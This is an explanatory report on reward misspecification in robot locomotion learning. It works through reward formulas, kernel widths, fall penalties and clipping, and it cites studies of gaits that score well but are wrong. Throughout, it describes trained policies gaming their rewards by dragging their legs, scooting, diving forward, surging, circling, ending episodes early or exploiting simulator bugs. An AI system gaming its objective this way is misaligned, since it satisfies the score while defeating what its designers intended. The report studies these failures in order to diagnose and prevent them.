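# Reward misspecification in legged and humanoid robot locomotion

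## How a locomotion reward is built and how it can be wrong

A walking robot needs a controller, a program that decides many times a second what each joint should do. Engineers can write the controller by hand or train it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a computer tries out movements on a simulated robot, a formula called the reward scores every moment, and a training algorithm shifts the controller towards movements that score higher. The designer usually wants something like walking at the requested speed in a steady, energy-efficient and recognisable gait, but the reward rarely captures all of that. Reward misspecification is the mismatch between the reward as written and the behaviour the designer wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on a misspecified reward without doing what the designer intended.

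In legged robots the mismatch is often easy to see. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that is told to trot but instead pulls itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. It earns the reward for forward motion, but it isn't trotting, because its diagonal pairs of legs don't move in alternation.

### The training loop

*CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller for the Lite3, a quadruped with twelve motorised joints. The training set-up is typical enough to use as a worked example.

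A physics simulator holds a model of the robot. At each time step the policy, a neural network, receives the joint positions and velocities, its own previous output, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, the trunk's velocity and the velocity that the operator commands. It returns twelve numbers. These are not motor torques but offsets $q_r$ from a default pose $q_0$, and a simple low-level controller turns them into torques:

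$$\tau = K_p\,(q_0 + q_r - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ and $\dot q$ are the measured joint positions and velocities. The first term acts like a spring that pulls each joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper. The simulator applies the torques and computes where the robot ends up, and the reward formula turns the result into one number $r_t$. Then the cycle repeats.

Training does not maximise any single $r_t$. It maximises the return, the discounted sum over an episode:

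$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies just below 1 and sets how much later rewards count in the sum. *Learning Spring Mass Locomotion* (Green, Godse and colleagues, 2021) used 0.99 for the two-legged robot Cassie, with 33 policy steps a second and episodes of at most 400 steps. With these values, a reward three seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward at the end of a full episode for about 2%.

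Both groups used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the network to make actions with better-than-expected returns more likely. Yang and colleagues ran 8,000 iterations in about four hours on a laptop with one graphics card. Training is fast enough that a designer can watch the result, change a reward weight and train again, and most do.

The finished network then runs on the real robot, in this case at 50 Hz and without further training. To prepare it for differences between simulated and real physics, Yang and colleagues randomized ground friction between 0.1 and 1.25, added trunk mass between −1 and 3 kg, and motor strength between 80% and 120% of nominal in the simulation. They still had to change the policy's inputs for the transfer to work. They removed forward velocity, which the real robot cannot measure directly, and supplied the last five observations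 instead of one because the robot otherwise vibrated.

### Fourteen terms and their weights

Nearly every locomotion reward is a weighted sum, $r_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$, in which each term $r_i$ measures one property of the motion. The table shows the full reward for the Lite3. The groups in the left column were added for this report, and a few terms could fit in more than one.

| Group | Term | Expression | Weight |
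|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Linear-velocity tracking | $\exp(-\lVert v^{\mathrm{cmd}}_{xy} - v_{xy}\rVert^2/\sigma)$ | 1.0 |
| Task | Yaw-rate tracking | $\exp(-(\omega^{\mathrm{cmd}}_z - \omega_z)^2/\sigma)$ | 0.5 |
| Stability | Vertical velocity | $v_z^2$ | −2.0 |
| Stability | Roll and pitch velocity | $\lVert\omega_{xy}\rVert^2$ | −0.05 |
| Effort | Torque | $\lVert\tau\rVert^2$ | −0.00001 |
| Effort | Joint acceleration | $\lVert(\dot q_t - \dot q_{t-1})/\Delta t\rVert^2$ | −0.00000025 |
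| Effort | Action rate | $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$ | −0.01 |
| Contact | Collision | number of contacts with force above 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Contact | Foot air time | $\sum (t^{\mathrm{air}} - 0.5)$, at touchdown | 1.0 |
| Contact | Foot slip | speed of each foot on the ground, summed | −0.05 |
| Posture | Trunk orientation | $\lVert g_{xy}\rVert^2$ | −0.2 |
| Posture | Trunk height | $(h - 0.36)^2$ | −1.0 |
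| Posture | Standstill pose | $\lVert q_{\mathrm{pen}} - q^{\mathrm{default}}_{\mathrm{pen}}\rVert_1$ | −0.05 |
| Posture | Joint position limits | $\sum$ overshoot beyond limit | −10.0 |

Only the two task terms depend on the operator's command. Each is a tracking kernel, a function that turns a velocity error into a value between 0 and 1, so together they contribute at most 1.5 per step. Every other term except foot air time can only reduce the reward. The vector $g_{xy}$ contains the x and y components of gravity in the trunk's frame and is zero when the trunk is level.

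The weights differ by a factor of forty million, mostly because the terms use different units. A term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the size its quantity actually reaches. If all twelve joints change speed by 1 rad/s within one 0.02-second step, the acceleration penalty is 0.0075. The penalty for a trunk 10 cm too low, a deep crouch for an animal of this size, is 0.01, less than one per cent of the available task reward. The penalty for a trunk tilted by 30 degrees is 0.05.

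The same arithmetic applies to the dragged hind legs. At 0.8 m/s, two feet sliding along the ground incur a penalty of $0.05 \times 1.6 = 0.08$ per step. A proper trot avoids that penalty, but if the trunk bobs up and down at 0.2 m/s, the vertical-velocity term subtracts $2.0 \times 0.04 = 0.08$. So if dragging kept the trunk steadier, the two gaits would receive nearly the same reward, even though any onlooker would spot the difference at once. These numbers are illustrative, not measured on the Lite3, and nothing suggests that Yang and colleagues' robot dragged its feet.

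A designer can control the scale better. For Cassie, Green and colleagues used five terms, each between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to 1, and gave 70% of the total to following a precomputed walking motion. The terms still conflict. The smoothness term reaches its maximum only if the motor commands never change, which is impossible while the robot follows a moving reference, and Green and colleagues note that no policy can reach the full score. Any weighted sum like this sets a trade-off between its terms, which the designer learns only after training.

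### The reward design problem

The designer, then, has two standards in play: the formula used in training, and the judgement passed on the trained robot. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave them separate names, reward and fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of programs that use language models to write rewards, restates their idea as an optimisation problem:

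$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces when it trains in the environment $M$ on the reward $R$, and $F$ is the fitness of that policy. Training involves chance, so the same reward yields somewhat different policies on different runs, and the expectation averages their fitness.

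The best reward therefore need not equal the fitness. Singh and his co-authors worked with a small grid world in which an agent must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Fitness counts the time steps without hunger and ignores thirst. Yet the best reward they found gave a hungry agent −0.01 if it had drunk and −0.05 if it had not, a hint that helped it learn. Most of the terms in the table above are similar hints. Low joint acceleration, for example, is not a goal in itself.

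A further difficulty in locomotion is that $F$ is seldom written down. Sadikoglu and colleagues define a "behavioral gap" as the expected discrepancy between the robot's motion and what the user had in mind, but concede that this is an implicit human criterion which their search never evaluates directly. When researchers do measure fitness separately, it can disagree with the reward. Yang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, RMA, trained on the same fourteen reward terms. Averaged over 25 combinations of load and terrain, RMA earned slightly more reward per step (0.0145 against 0.0143). With the trunk at three times its normal mass, however, RMA walked ten metres without falling in 36.4% of trials and the new method in 64.5%. A per-step average probably doesn't reflect many of the falls, so this is weak evidence against the reward, but a good reason not to judge a policy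 by its reward alone.

### Reward, simulator or optimiser

Suppose the video shows a robot dragging its hind legs. The fault may lie in any of three parts of $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$, which need different repairs even though the resulting behavior looks the same on video. The reward $R$ may score dragging as highly as trotting. The simulator $M$ may have the friction wrong, so that dragging is easy in simulation but impossible on a real floor; gaining reward in this way is called simulator exploitation. Or the learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ may have settled early on pulling with the front legs, although trotting would have scored higher.

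Researchers can test a reward by scoring the intended gait with the same formula, simulator and command as the learned gait, then comparing the returns. The example of the intended gait must come from a source other than the policy under test, such as a hand-tuned controller or a recorded motion. If the intended gait scores lower, the reward as evaluated in that simulator favours the wrong motion, and better training will make the problem worse. If it scores higher, the optimiser has failed to find it. If the returns are nearly equal, the formula does not separate the two gaits, and which one emerges is a matter of luck.

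*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports part of such a test. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid problems, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was responsible, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned comparable reward, so the problem does not depend on the optimiser. The experiment shows that bad gaits can earn high reward, but not that they earn more than good ones, because it lacks a score for an ordinary human-like walk.

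The same comparison works before any training. CARD, one of the automated methods in that paper, keeps motions from earlier rounds and accepts a new reward only if it ranks successful motions above failed ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this idea into a general metric that measures how well the reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. The paper acknowledges that the metric is only as good as the person's stated preferences.

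Running the same policy under other physics can show whether the simulator is at fault. The test can use a second simulator, altered friction and contact settings, or the robot itself. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible only because of a bug. They count such cases as misspecification because the designer's assumptions about the physics were part of the task description. That is defensible, but a narrower definition that excludes simulator bugs is more practical here, because changing the reward weights cannot fix them. If a motion disappears under other physics, the simulator is probably the cause, whereas a motion that survives on hardware probably comes from the reward or the optimiser. A fall on hardware reveals little about the cause, because the policy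 may have exploited nothing and simply met a delay or friction that the simulator lacked.

Some failures can be attributed to either the simulator or the reward. Green and colleagues report that without their smoothness term, the policy can end up oscillating its motor commands rapidly, which does no harm in simulation but works badly on the robot. The problem could be that the simulator doesn't reproduce the harm or that the reward doesn't penalize the oscillation. They modelled the motor delay and also added the smoothness term.

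Training for longer, from other random starting points, or with another algorithm can show whether the optimiser is at fault. If the fault goes away and the return rises, the earlier run was stuck. If the fault appears only with more training, while the return rises, the optimiser is exploiting a flaw in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that a strong algorithm can find an exploit that a weaker one would miss.

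Whether a reward works can depend heavily on the learning procedure. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, which returned to the hungry-and-thirsty grid world. One reward led to an average cumulative fitness of 232,055 with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. They also trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the resulting fitness. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The size of the effect may not carry over from a grid world to a robot, but a reward still has to be judged together with the learner. This matters when diagnosing a fault. Changing the discount factor changes the return, and therefore which motion is optimal, so a fault that disappears after that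 change does not show that the optimiser was stuck. Running more iterations or using a new random seed is a better test because neither changes the objective.

### How practitioners arrive at a reward

Sadikoglu and colleagues, citing Booth and colleagues, write that 92% of practitioners rely on manual reward tuning and 89% report suboptimal rewards. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people at two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward within the past year. Twelve had most recently worked on a robotics task. The 92% comes from the 22 respondents who had refined their reward by trial and error.

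The 89% figure is less reliable. The survey's 24 respondents could tick several answers to a question about whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training. Seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole in the reward, thirteen had seen performance level off and changed the reward, eleven had seen it level off and changed the algorithm or its settings, and four ticked "No". Since 31 of the 35 ticks, or 89%, were affirmative, the figure probably counts ticks rather than people. If the four who ticked "No" ticked nothing else, at most 20 of the 24 respondents (83%) saw suboptimal behaviour. The question was also about behaviour rather than rewards, so the most direct measure of reward hacking is the seven respondents (29%) who saw the agent exploit a loophole.

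The same survey shows that people rarely run the comparison of returns described above. Eighteen respondents judged their reward by watching the trained agent, fifteen by plotting a performance measure, and only two by scoring example trajectories. Fifteen had started from a reward someone else had written.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) provides similar evidence from a neighbouring field. All eight research groups that, when asked, described how they chose the rewards for their published driving systems had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the policy looked satisfactory. Of ten papers examined closely, only one fully stated its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. The Lite3 table is better than most, but it omits the kernel width $\sigma$, so readers can't calculate how much a given velocity error reduces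 the reward.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for the grid world in an hour. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of food and water. The usual cause was setting rewards by how good each state is in itself, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because having drunk is better than not having drunk. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the learner adds rewards up. Only 30% of participants said anything to show that they had the sum in mind.

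## Velocity tracking: standing still, surging and circling

The velocity term is usually the largest positive term in a locomotion reward, and most designers give it the same tracking kernel as the Lite3 reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{track}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_{\mathrm{cmd}} - v\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $v_{\mathrm{cmd}}$ is the trunk's commanded velocity, $v$ is its measured velocity, and the constant σ sets how quickly the reward falls from 1 as the error grows. A common choice for σ is 0.25. Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert (2022) used this value in *Visual CPG-RL* for the Go1, a small commercial quadruped, and *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) still uses it.

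### Standing still

A motionless robot has an error equal to the command. With σ = 0.25 it therefore earns 0.70 of the maximum when the command is 0.3 m/s, 0.37 at 0.5 m/s and 0.02 at 1.0 m/s. Training doesn't use a single command, though. The simulator draws a new one every few seconds, usually at random from a fixed range. If the forward command is uniform between −1 and 1 m/s, a robot that never moves earns on average

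$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} e^{-v^2/0.25}\,dv \approx 0.44$$

Adding a sideways command drawn independently from the same range reduces the motionless robot's reward to $0.44^2 \approx 0.19$. The robot earns much more when the commands are slower. With commands between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s on one axis, it earns 0.75.

Bellegarda and colleagues trained with slow commands of up to 0.6 m/s forwards or backwards, 0.4 m/s sideways and 0.8 rad/s of turning, each with its own kernel. If the commands were drawn uniformly, a robot standing still would have earned about 68% of the available tracking reward. Their robots still walked, in more than 250 hardware experiments. So generous partial credit doesn't make a policy stand still unless something else makes the remaining 32% hard to reach or not worth reaching, such as penalties on effort or early attempts at walking that mostly end in falls.

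*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes such a trap. Its robots, assembled from self-contained leg modules, could get stuck standing still because a motionless robot scores perfectly on smooth actions and has almost no angular velocity. The researchers kept the weight of the angular-velocity term at 0.2 for the first 200,000 steps, until the robot had learned to walk, and then raised it to 0.4 to make the robot walk straight. The Lite3 reward has the same trap. When the operator commands 0.5 m/s straight ahead, a motionless robot earns the full yaw-rate term and, if σ is 0.25, 58% of the total task reward.

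The simplest fix is to leave out small commands. If the range is still ±1 m/s but the simulator never draws a speed below 0.2 m/s, the motionless robot's average reward falls from 0.44 to 0.31, and with a minimum of 0.5 m/s it falls to 0.14. However, the policy then gets no practice at slow walking. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) uses a much lower threshold, switching to a separate reward for holding still when the command is below 0.05 m/s. This makes standing a separate task, but cutting such commands from the ±1 m/s range would lower the average reward only to 0.41.

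Designers often start with slow commands and widen the range as the policy improves. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) divides the possible commands into a grid and uses the tracking error to decide when to unlock more of it, because policies struggle to learn high speeds that are introduced too early. But this means training begins with the commands for which standing still gets the most reward. If faster commands were unlocked at 80% of the maximum tracking reward, a motionless robot would meet that threshold for every command up to 0.24 m/s.

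A test based on distance avoids this. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) moves a robot to harder terrain only after it has walked more than half the distance that perfect tracking would have covered in the episode. A motionless robot still collects its partial reward on flat ground, but it can't pass the test, so its terrain level stays at the bottom and the designer can see the problem.

### Surging

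Near its peak the kernel curves downwards, so a steady speed earns more than one that fluctuates around the same average. Further out it curves upwards and the advantage reverses. The second derivative changes sign at an error of

$$e = \sqrt{\sigma/2} \approx 0.35 \text{ m/s}$$

Suppose the command is 1.2 m/s and the robot can't average more than 0.6 m/s. If it moves steadily at 0.6 m/s, its error is always 0.6 m/s and it earns an average reward of 0.24. If it lunges at 1.2 m/s half the time and stops for the other half, its error alternates between 0 and 1.2 m/s and it earns an average of 0.50. A real robot can't change speed instantly, but it still earns an average of 0.37 if it speeds up and slows down at a constant rate between 0 and 1.2 m/s.

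The 0.35 m/s threshold applies to small fluctuations in speed; large ones can increase the average reward even below that threshold. A robot that averages 0.9 m/s under the same command receives an average reward of 0.70 if it moves steadily, but 0.75 if it moves at the commanded speed for three quarters of the time and stands still for the rest.

These figures come from arithmetic and cover only the tracking term. Penalties on acceleration and torque would reduce the gain. The example also assumes that the robot can reach the commanded speed briefly but not hold it, as might happen with a heavy load, on stairs, or under a command that no gait can satisfy.

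A program that draws speed and turning rate independently will generate some commands far beyond what a robot can physically follow. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), which trains for speeds above 10 m/s, finds that stable motion is roughly bounded by $v\omega \approx \mu g$, where $\omega$ is the turning rate, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ gravity. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a robot running at 5 m/s can turn at about 1.6 rad/s at most. The paper therefore explores the feasible range cell by cell, widens the forward range in its first stage from ±1 m/s to between −2 and 6 m/s, and limits how fast a command may change. These measures are meant to help exploration and stability, but they should also keep the robot near the top of the kernel, where surging loses reward.

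*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) notes that speed oscillates around the command in all legged systems, including humans, and reports an average-velocity error of 2.2% for the quadruped ANYmal. This measure can't reveal surging, because a robot that alternates evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s still averages a commanded 1.0 m/s.

When the robot's velocity is close to the command, the kernel's downward curve creates a different bias, towards steady speed. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) argues that velocity tracking strongly favours trotting, because a trotting robot can hold its trunk at nearly constant speed. It argues that tracking also favours many small steps, because they keep the trunk's oscillation low.

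A quadratic penalty, $-k\lVert v_{\mathrm{cmd}} - v\rVert^2$, would remove the incentive to surge. It curves downwards everywhere, so in the first example the steady robot loses $0.36k$ per step and the surging one $0.72k$. The penalty for standing still also grows with the command. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) used this form and found that its quadruped Raibo tracked commands less accurately than under an exponential kernel. With the exponential kernel and readjusted weights, the difference disappeared. The paper attributes the gap to the kernel, but the weights changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the kernel's effect. A purely negative reward also gives the robot a reason to end the episode early.

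### How wide the kernel should be

A smaller σ removes most of the reward for standing still, but it also removes the signal that an untrained robot needs to learn. If an untrained robot standing still under a command of 1.0 m/s starts to creep forward at 0.1 m/s, its reward rises by 0.02 with σ = 0.25. With σ = 0.016, the reward rises by about $10^{-22}$, far too little for any learning algorithm to use.

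Published values of σ differ by a factor of at least a hundred, from 0.5 for a wheeled-legged robot to 0.005 for a very small quadruped. Papers also define the kernel differently, so the same σ can give different widths. In *AURA*, Zhu, Tanaka and Hong (2025) had a language model write the rewards for a humanoid 0.6 m tall. One file sets σ to 0.09, with a comment claiming that the tighter value "enforces true walking/stepping". The paper's appendix defines the kernel with $2\sigma^2$ in the denominator, so 0.09 is equivalent to about 0.016 in the notation used here. Other software, such as the training code documented in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, divides the error by σ itself, so 0.09 needs no conversion. *Around the World* (Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong, 2026) used 0.005, also in the notation used here, for a 270 g quadruped. The table gives the share of the maximum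 reward that a motionless robot would earn under each kernel.

| σ in the form above | Source | 0.15 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Bellegarda and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 0.09 | Zhu and colleagues, if the code divides by σ | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| 0.016 | Zhu and colleagues, by their appendix | 0.25 | 0.004 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
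| 0.005 | Flores Alvarez and colleagues | 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The comment about true stepping is a statement of intent. The same reward file also includes a bonus, with a weight of 2.0, for time the feet spend in the air, so the humanoid's walking can't be credited to σ alone.

The value 0.005 is less extreme than it looks, because Flores Alvarez and colleagues tested their robot at only 0.15 m/s. A motionless robot's reward depends only on $v_{\mathrm{cmd}}^2/\sigma$, so σ = 0.005 at 0.15 m/s is as strict as σ = 0.25 at 1.06 m/s. With σ = 0.25, their robot could have earned 91% of the forward-velocity reward without moving.

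On a larger robot, the same narrow kernel would penalise ordinary walking. If the trunk's speed oscillates by 0.1 m/s either side of the commanded speed, the average reward is 0.98 with σ = 0.25 and 0.47 with σ = 0.005. Training with the narrow kernel would strongly favour suppressing the oscillation, perhaps by shuffling.

A second term can supply a slope where the kernel is flat. Flores Alvarez and colleagues add a small quadratic penalty on the velocity error. With their weights, this penalty becomes steeper than the kernel once the forward error exceeds about 0.19 m/s. The reward for the wheeled-legged robots adds the product $v_{\mathrm{des}} \cdot v$ of desired and actual velocity to a kernel with σ = 0.5, so even slow movement in the right direction earns reward. But this product keeps growing past the target. In the formula as published, the reward for a command of 1 m/s peaks at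 1.3 m/s. For commands above about 1.2 m/s, it keeps rising with speed, and only the motors and the other reward terms limit how fast the robot goes.

*Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) combines a narrow reward term with a large weight and a wide one with a small weight. It applies them to position, but the idea also applies to velocity. The wide term guides the policy early in training and the narrow term rewards precision, while neither rewards overshooting the target.

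Another option is to start training with a wide σ and narrow it over time. A policy would first learn to move at all and then lose the reward for moving badly. This reasoning comes from the formula, and no controlled comparison supports it. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) does the reverse, increasing σ with speed and terrain difficulty, because its robots often failed to track velocity on waves, stairs and obstacles as the command range grew from 0.5 to 1.5.

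The two ideas conflict less than they seem to. When commands triple and σ stays fixed, $v_{\mathrm{cmd}}^2/\sigma$ rises ninefold, and a motionless robot's reward drops from 0.37 to about 0.0001. Widening the command range therefore already narrows the kernel relative to the task. Past some point, the risk becomes that the robot gets no useful signal, rather than that it stands still, and relaxing σ makes sense. Scaling σ with the square of the command would keep the reward for standing equally low at every speed.

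### Circling and diving

Most rewards measure the velocity $v$ in the robot's own frame of reference, because an operator with a joystick gives commands from the robot's point of view. A robot told to walk forward at 0.5 m/s can therefore match the command perfectly while also turning at 0.5 rad/s, which takes it round a circle with a radius of 1 m and back to its starting point after 12.6 seconds. osrbot's *Design Notes*, the documentation of a hobby project, describes this fault and how it was fixed by penalizing yaw rate and sideways velocity.

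Measuring velocity along the robot's own forward axis can reward falling. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a real quadruped learned to walk by trial and error without a simulator, and in early experiments it dived onto its head. When the trunk tips forward, the forward axis points towards the floor, so falling counts as fast forward motion. The researchers then projected the forward velocity onto the ground plane. They also compared a built-in velocity estimator with a VR tracking system and found that the estimator consistently underestimated speed. A robot rewarded using that estimate would have to exceed the target speed to earn full reward.

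A yaw-rate term with a large enough weight prevents circling, which projection can't do because a circle lies in the ground plane. Bellegarda and colleagues weight forward, sideways and yaw tracking in the ratio 3:0.75:0.5. They chose the high forward weight so that the robot would turn when it met an obstacle instead of stopping. With these weights, a robot with correct forward and sideways speed keeps at least 88% of the tracking reward however fast it spins.

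Even a heavier yaw term barely penalizes slow drift. With the Lite3 weights and σ = 0.25, an unwanted turn of 0.1 rad/s reduces the task reward by only 1.3%, but it rotates the robot by 115 degrees over a 20-second episode. The yaw-rate term measures the error at each instant and not the accumulated heading error, so a reward for straight walking needs a term for the heading itself. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) includes a term that compares the robot's orientation with one that faces straight ahead, and it also penalizes sideways velocity to counter long-term drift.

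### Which limbs do the work

All these terms describe the trunk. The quadruped in *ROOT* that pulls itself along with its front legs can track its command perfectly, because the formula doesn't include its hind legs.

In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker on its torso velocity alone. The reward grows linearly from 1/6 at rest to 1 at the commanded speed, and surging past that speed adds nothing. The walker learned to scoot along with the top of its torso on the ground. A simulated Go2 quadruped, trained on velocity tracking and forward progress, vibrated its legs.

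The researchers then left the rewards unchanged and replaced 25% of the training data with recorded motion from a conventional controller. The walker now learned to walk upright, and the quadruped trotted in all five runs. The good and bad gaits earned similar returns, so the problem is what the reward measures, and changing the kernel shape or σ would not fix it.

One remedy is to reward foot movement as well. *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020) adds a term, with half the weight of the torso term, for moving the feet in the commanded direction, and reports more robust and data-efficient learning. The term averages the ground speed of all the feet. A swinging foot adds a lot to this average and a planted foot adds nothing, but a foot that slides along under the trunk also adds to it, and over a whole stride it covers the same distance as one that steps. If the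 reward is proportional to speed, the robot therefore receives as much for dragging its hind feet as for stepping with them.

Footstep targets are more specific. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) rewards a humanoid for bringing a foot within a set distance of the next planned step and for moving its trunk towards that step. This progress reward made a trunk velocity term unnecessary. However, the method needs a planner that decides where the feet should go, and therefore much of the gait.

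### Position goals

*Advanced Skills* drops the velocity command and rewards the robot for reaching a position, so the trunk can speed up and slow down within a stride without penalty. ANYmal learned an asymmetric, three-phase gait with larger and smoother steps. The paper describes this gait as looking organic, unlike that of the velocity-tracking policy.

The new reward does not specify which way the robot should face. The policy learned to walk in only one direction, diagonally to its body, and turned around instead of walking sideways or backwards. This is inconvenient if the robot has to go back and forth repeatedly.

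Position goals also change the incentive to stand still. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* gives the position reward only during a short period at the end of the episode, so a robot that waits far from the target earns almost nothing. This makes the reward sparse, which is why the method needs its wide second term. It also penalizes velocity commands that are too small while the target is distant, apparently because the position goal alone might not keep the robot moving.

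## Survival, termination and uprightness terms

Most training programs end an episode when the robot falls, so it earns no further reward. Whether that deters falling depends on the reward the robot would have earned by staying up.

### When falling pays

Suppose an untrained policy tracks its command badly and moves jerkily, so that its average step is worth −0.02. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on forever is worth

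$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times (-0.02) = \frac{-0.02}{1-0.99} = -2$$

Falling at once is worth 0, so falling is the better choice. A penalty $P$ for the fall can reverse this. A robot that falls after $T$ steps has a return of

$$-2\,(1-0.99^T) - 0.99^T P = -2 + 0.99^T\,(2 - P)$$

If the penalty $P$ is below 2, the return is highest when the robot falls immediately. If $P$ is above 2, every delay in falling raises the return, so the robot should never fall. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.998 raises this threshold from 2 to 10.

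Irpan (2018), in an essay on the difficulties of reinforcement learning, retells a colleague's story of a simulated agent that ended its episodes early. The agent had to navigate a room, and the episode ended without penalty if it walked out of bounds. Negative reward was plentiful and positive reward hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as it could. The story is second-hand, but the behavior is expected when ending an episode gives a higher return than continuing to collect negative reward.

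Some locomotion rewards contain the same incentive by design. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* subtracts a constant from the reward at every time step until the robot is close to its target. This encourages the robot to hurry, but alone it would also encourage an early fall. The reward therefore includes a fixed penalty for falling, and a fallen robot also loses the position reward at the end of the episode.

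Many designers use a survival bonus instead, a constant $b$ for every step the robot stays up. If the robot falls after $T$ steps, the bonus adds

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

In an episode that ends only when the robot falls, a survival bonus of $b$ per step is equivalent to a constant return of $b/(1-\gamma)$ minus a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ at the fall. The constant is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which one is best. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 0.02 per step therefore has the same effect on the best policy as a penalty of 2 for falling.

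If no episode can end early, the bonus has no such effect. *Robot Crash Course* (2025), which trains a robot to fall softly into a chosen pose, adds a constant positive offset so that rewards are positive from the start of training. When episodes are equally long, the offset adds the same amount to every return, so it doesn't change which motion is best, though it may help the learning algorithm.

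The size of a fall penalty is easy to misjudge because the penalty applies once, while the other terms apply at every step. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces the simulation toolkit Isaac Lab's reward settings for the H1, a full-sized humanoid. The termination weight is −200, against 1.0 each for linear-velocity and yaw-rate tracking. If the software multiplies every weight by a time step of 0.02 seconds, the penalty is 4 and perfect tracking earns 0.04 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, perfect tracking forever is also worth 4. The penalty therefore only doubles what a perfect walker loses by falling, and it no longer deters falls if the average reward per step is below −0.04.

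Episodes also end when time runs out, and a training program that treats this as a fall estimates future reward incorrectly. A robot that receives a reward of 1 per step would seem to lose 100 in future reward at the time limit, and it can't observe the cause because its inputs don't include the elapsed time. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the predicted future reward when an episode times out, so that only a real fall cuts the return short. They found that popular implementations of the time did not distinguish timeouts from falls.

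### Clipping the total at zero

Another common remedy is to replace any negative total with zero:

$$r_t = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i w_i\, r_i\Big)$$

This setting is named `only_positive_rewards` in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* and is on by default. No step can then have a reward below 0, so carrying on is never worse than falling. But in the example above, both are worth 0. Staying up is better only if it leads to positive reward later in the episode or if falling carries a separate penalty. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py* adds the fall penalty after clipping, so the clip can't erase it, but the penalty's default weight is zero.

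The drawback of clipping is that once the sum is negative, further bad behaviour goes unpenalised. In the Lite3 reward, the joint-limit term has a weight of −10, so a total overshoot of 0.15 rad cancels the full task reward of 1.5. With clipping, an overshoot of 0.5 rad would reduce the reward no further. An untrained policy whose penalties exceed its tracking reward receives zero however much it flails, so the reward on those steps does not favour calmer motion.

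Clipping also favours concentrating bad behaviour in a few steps. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for tracking and incurs penalties totalling 3 over ten steps. If the penalties are evenly spread, it keeps 0.7 per step, or 7 in total. If they all fall on one step, it keeps 9, because that step's reward is clipped from -2 to 0. Without clipping, both patterns earn 7. Many penalties are squared, so a burst is penalised more than the same effort spread out, but clipping still limits how much reward the burst can take away.

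A constant offset avoids both problems because it doesn't change the differences in reward between steps. But when a fall ends the episode, the offset acts as a survival bonus, which can be too large.

### When standing is the safest way to earn

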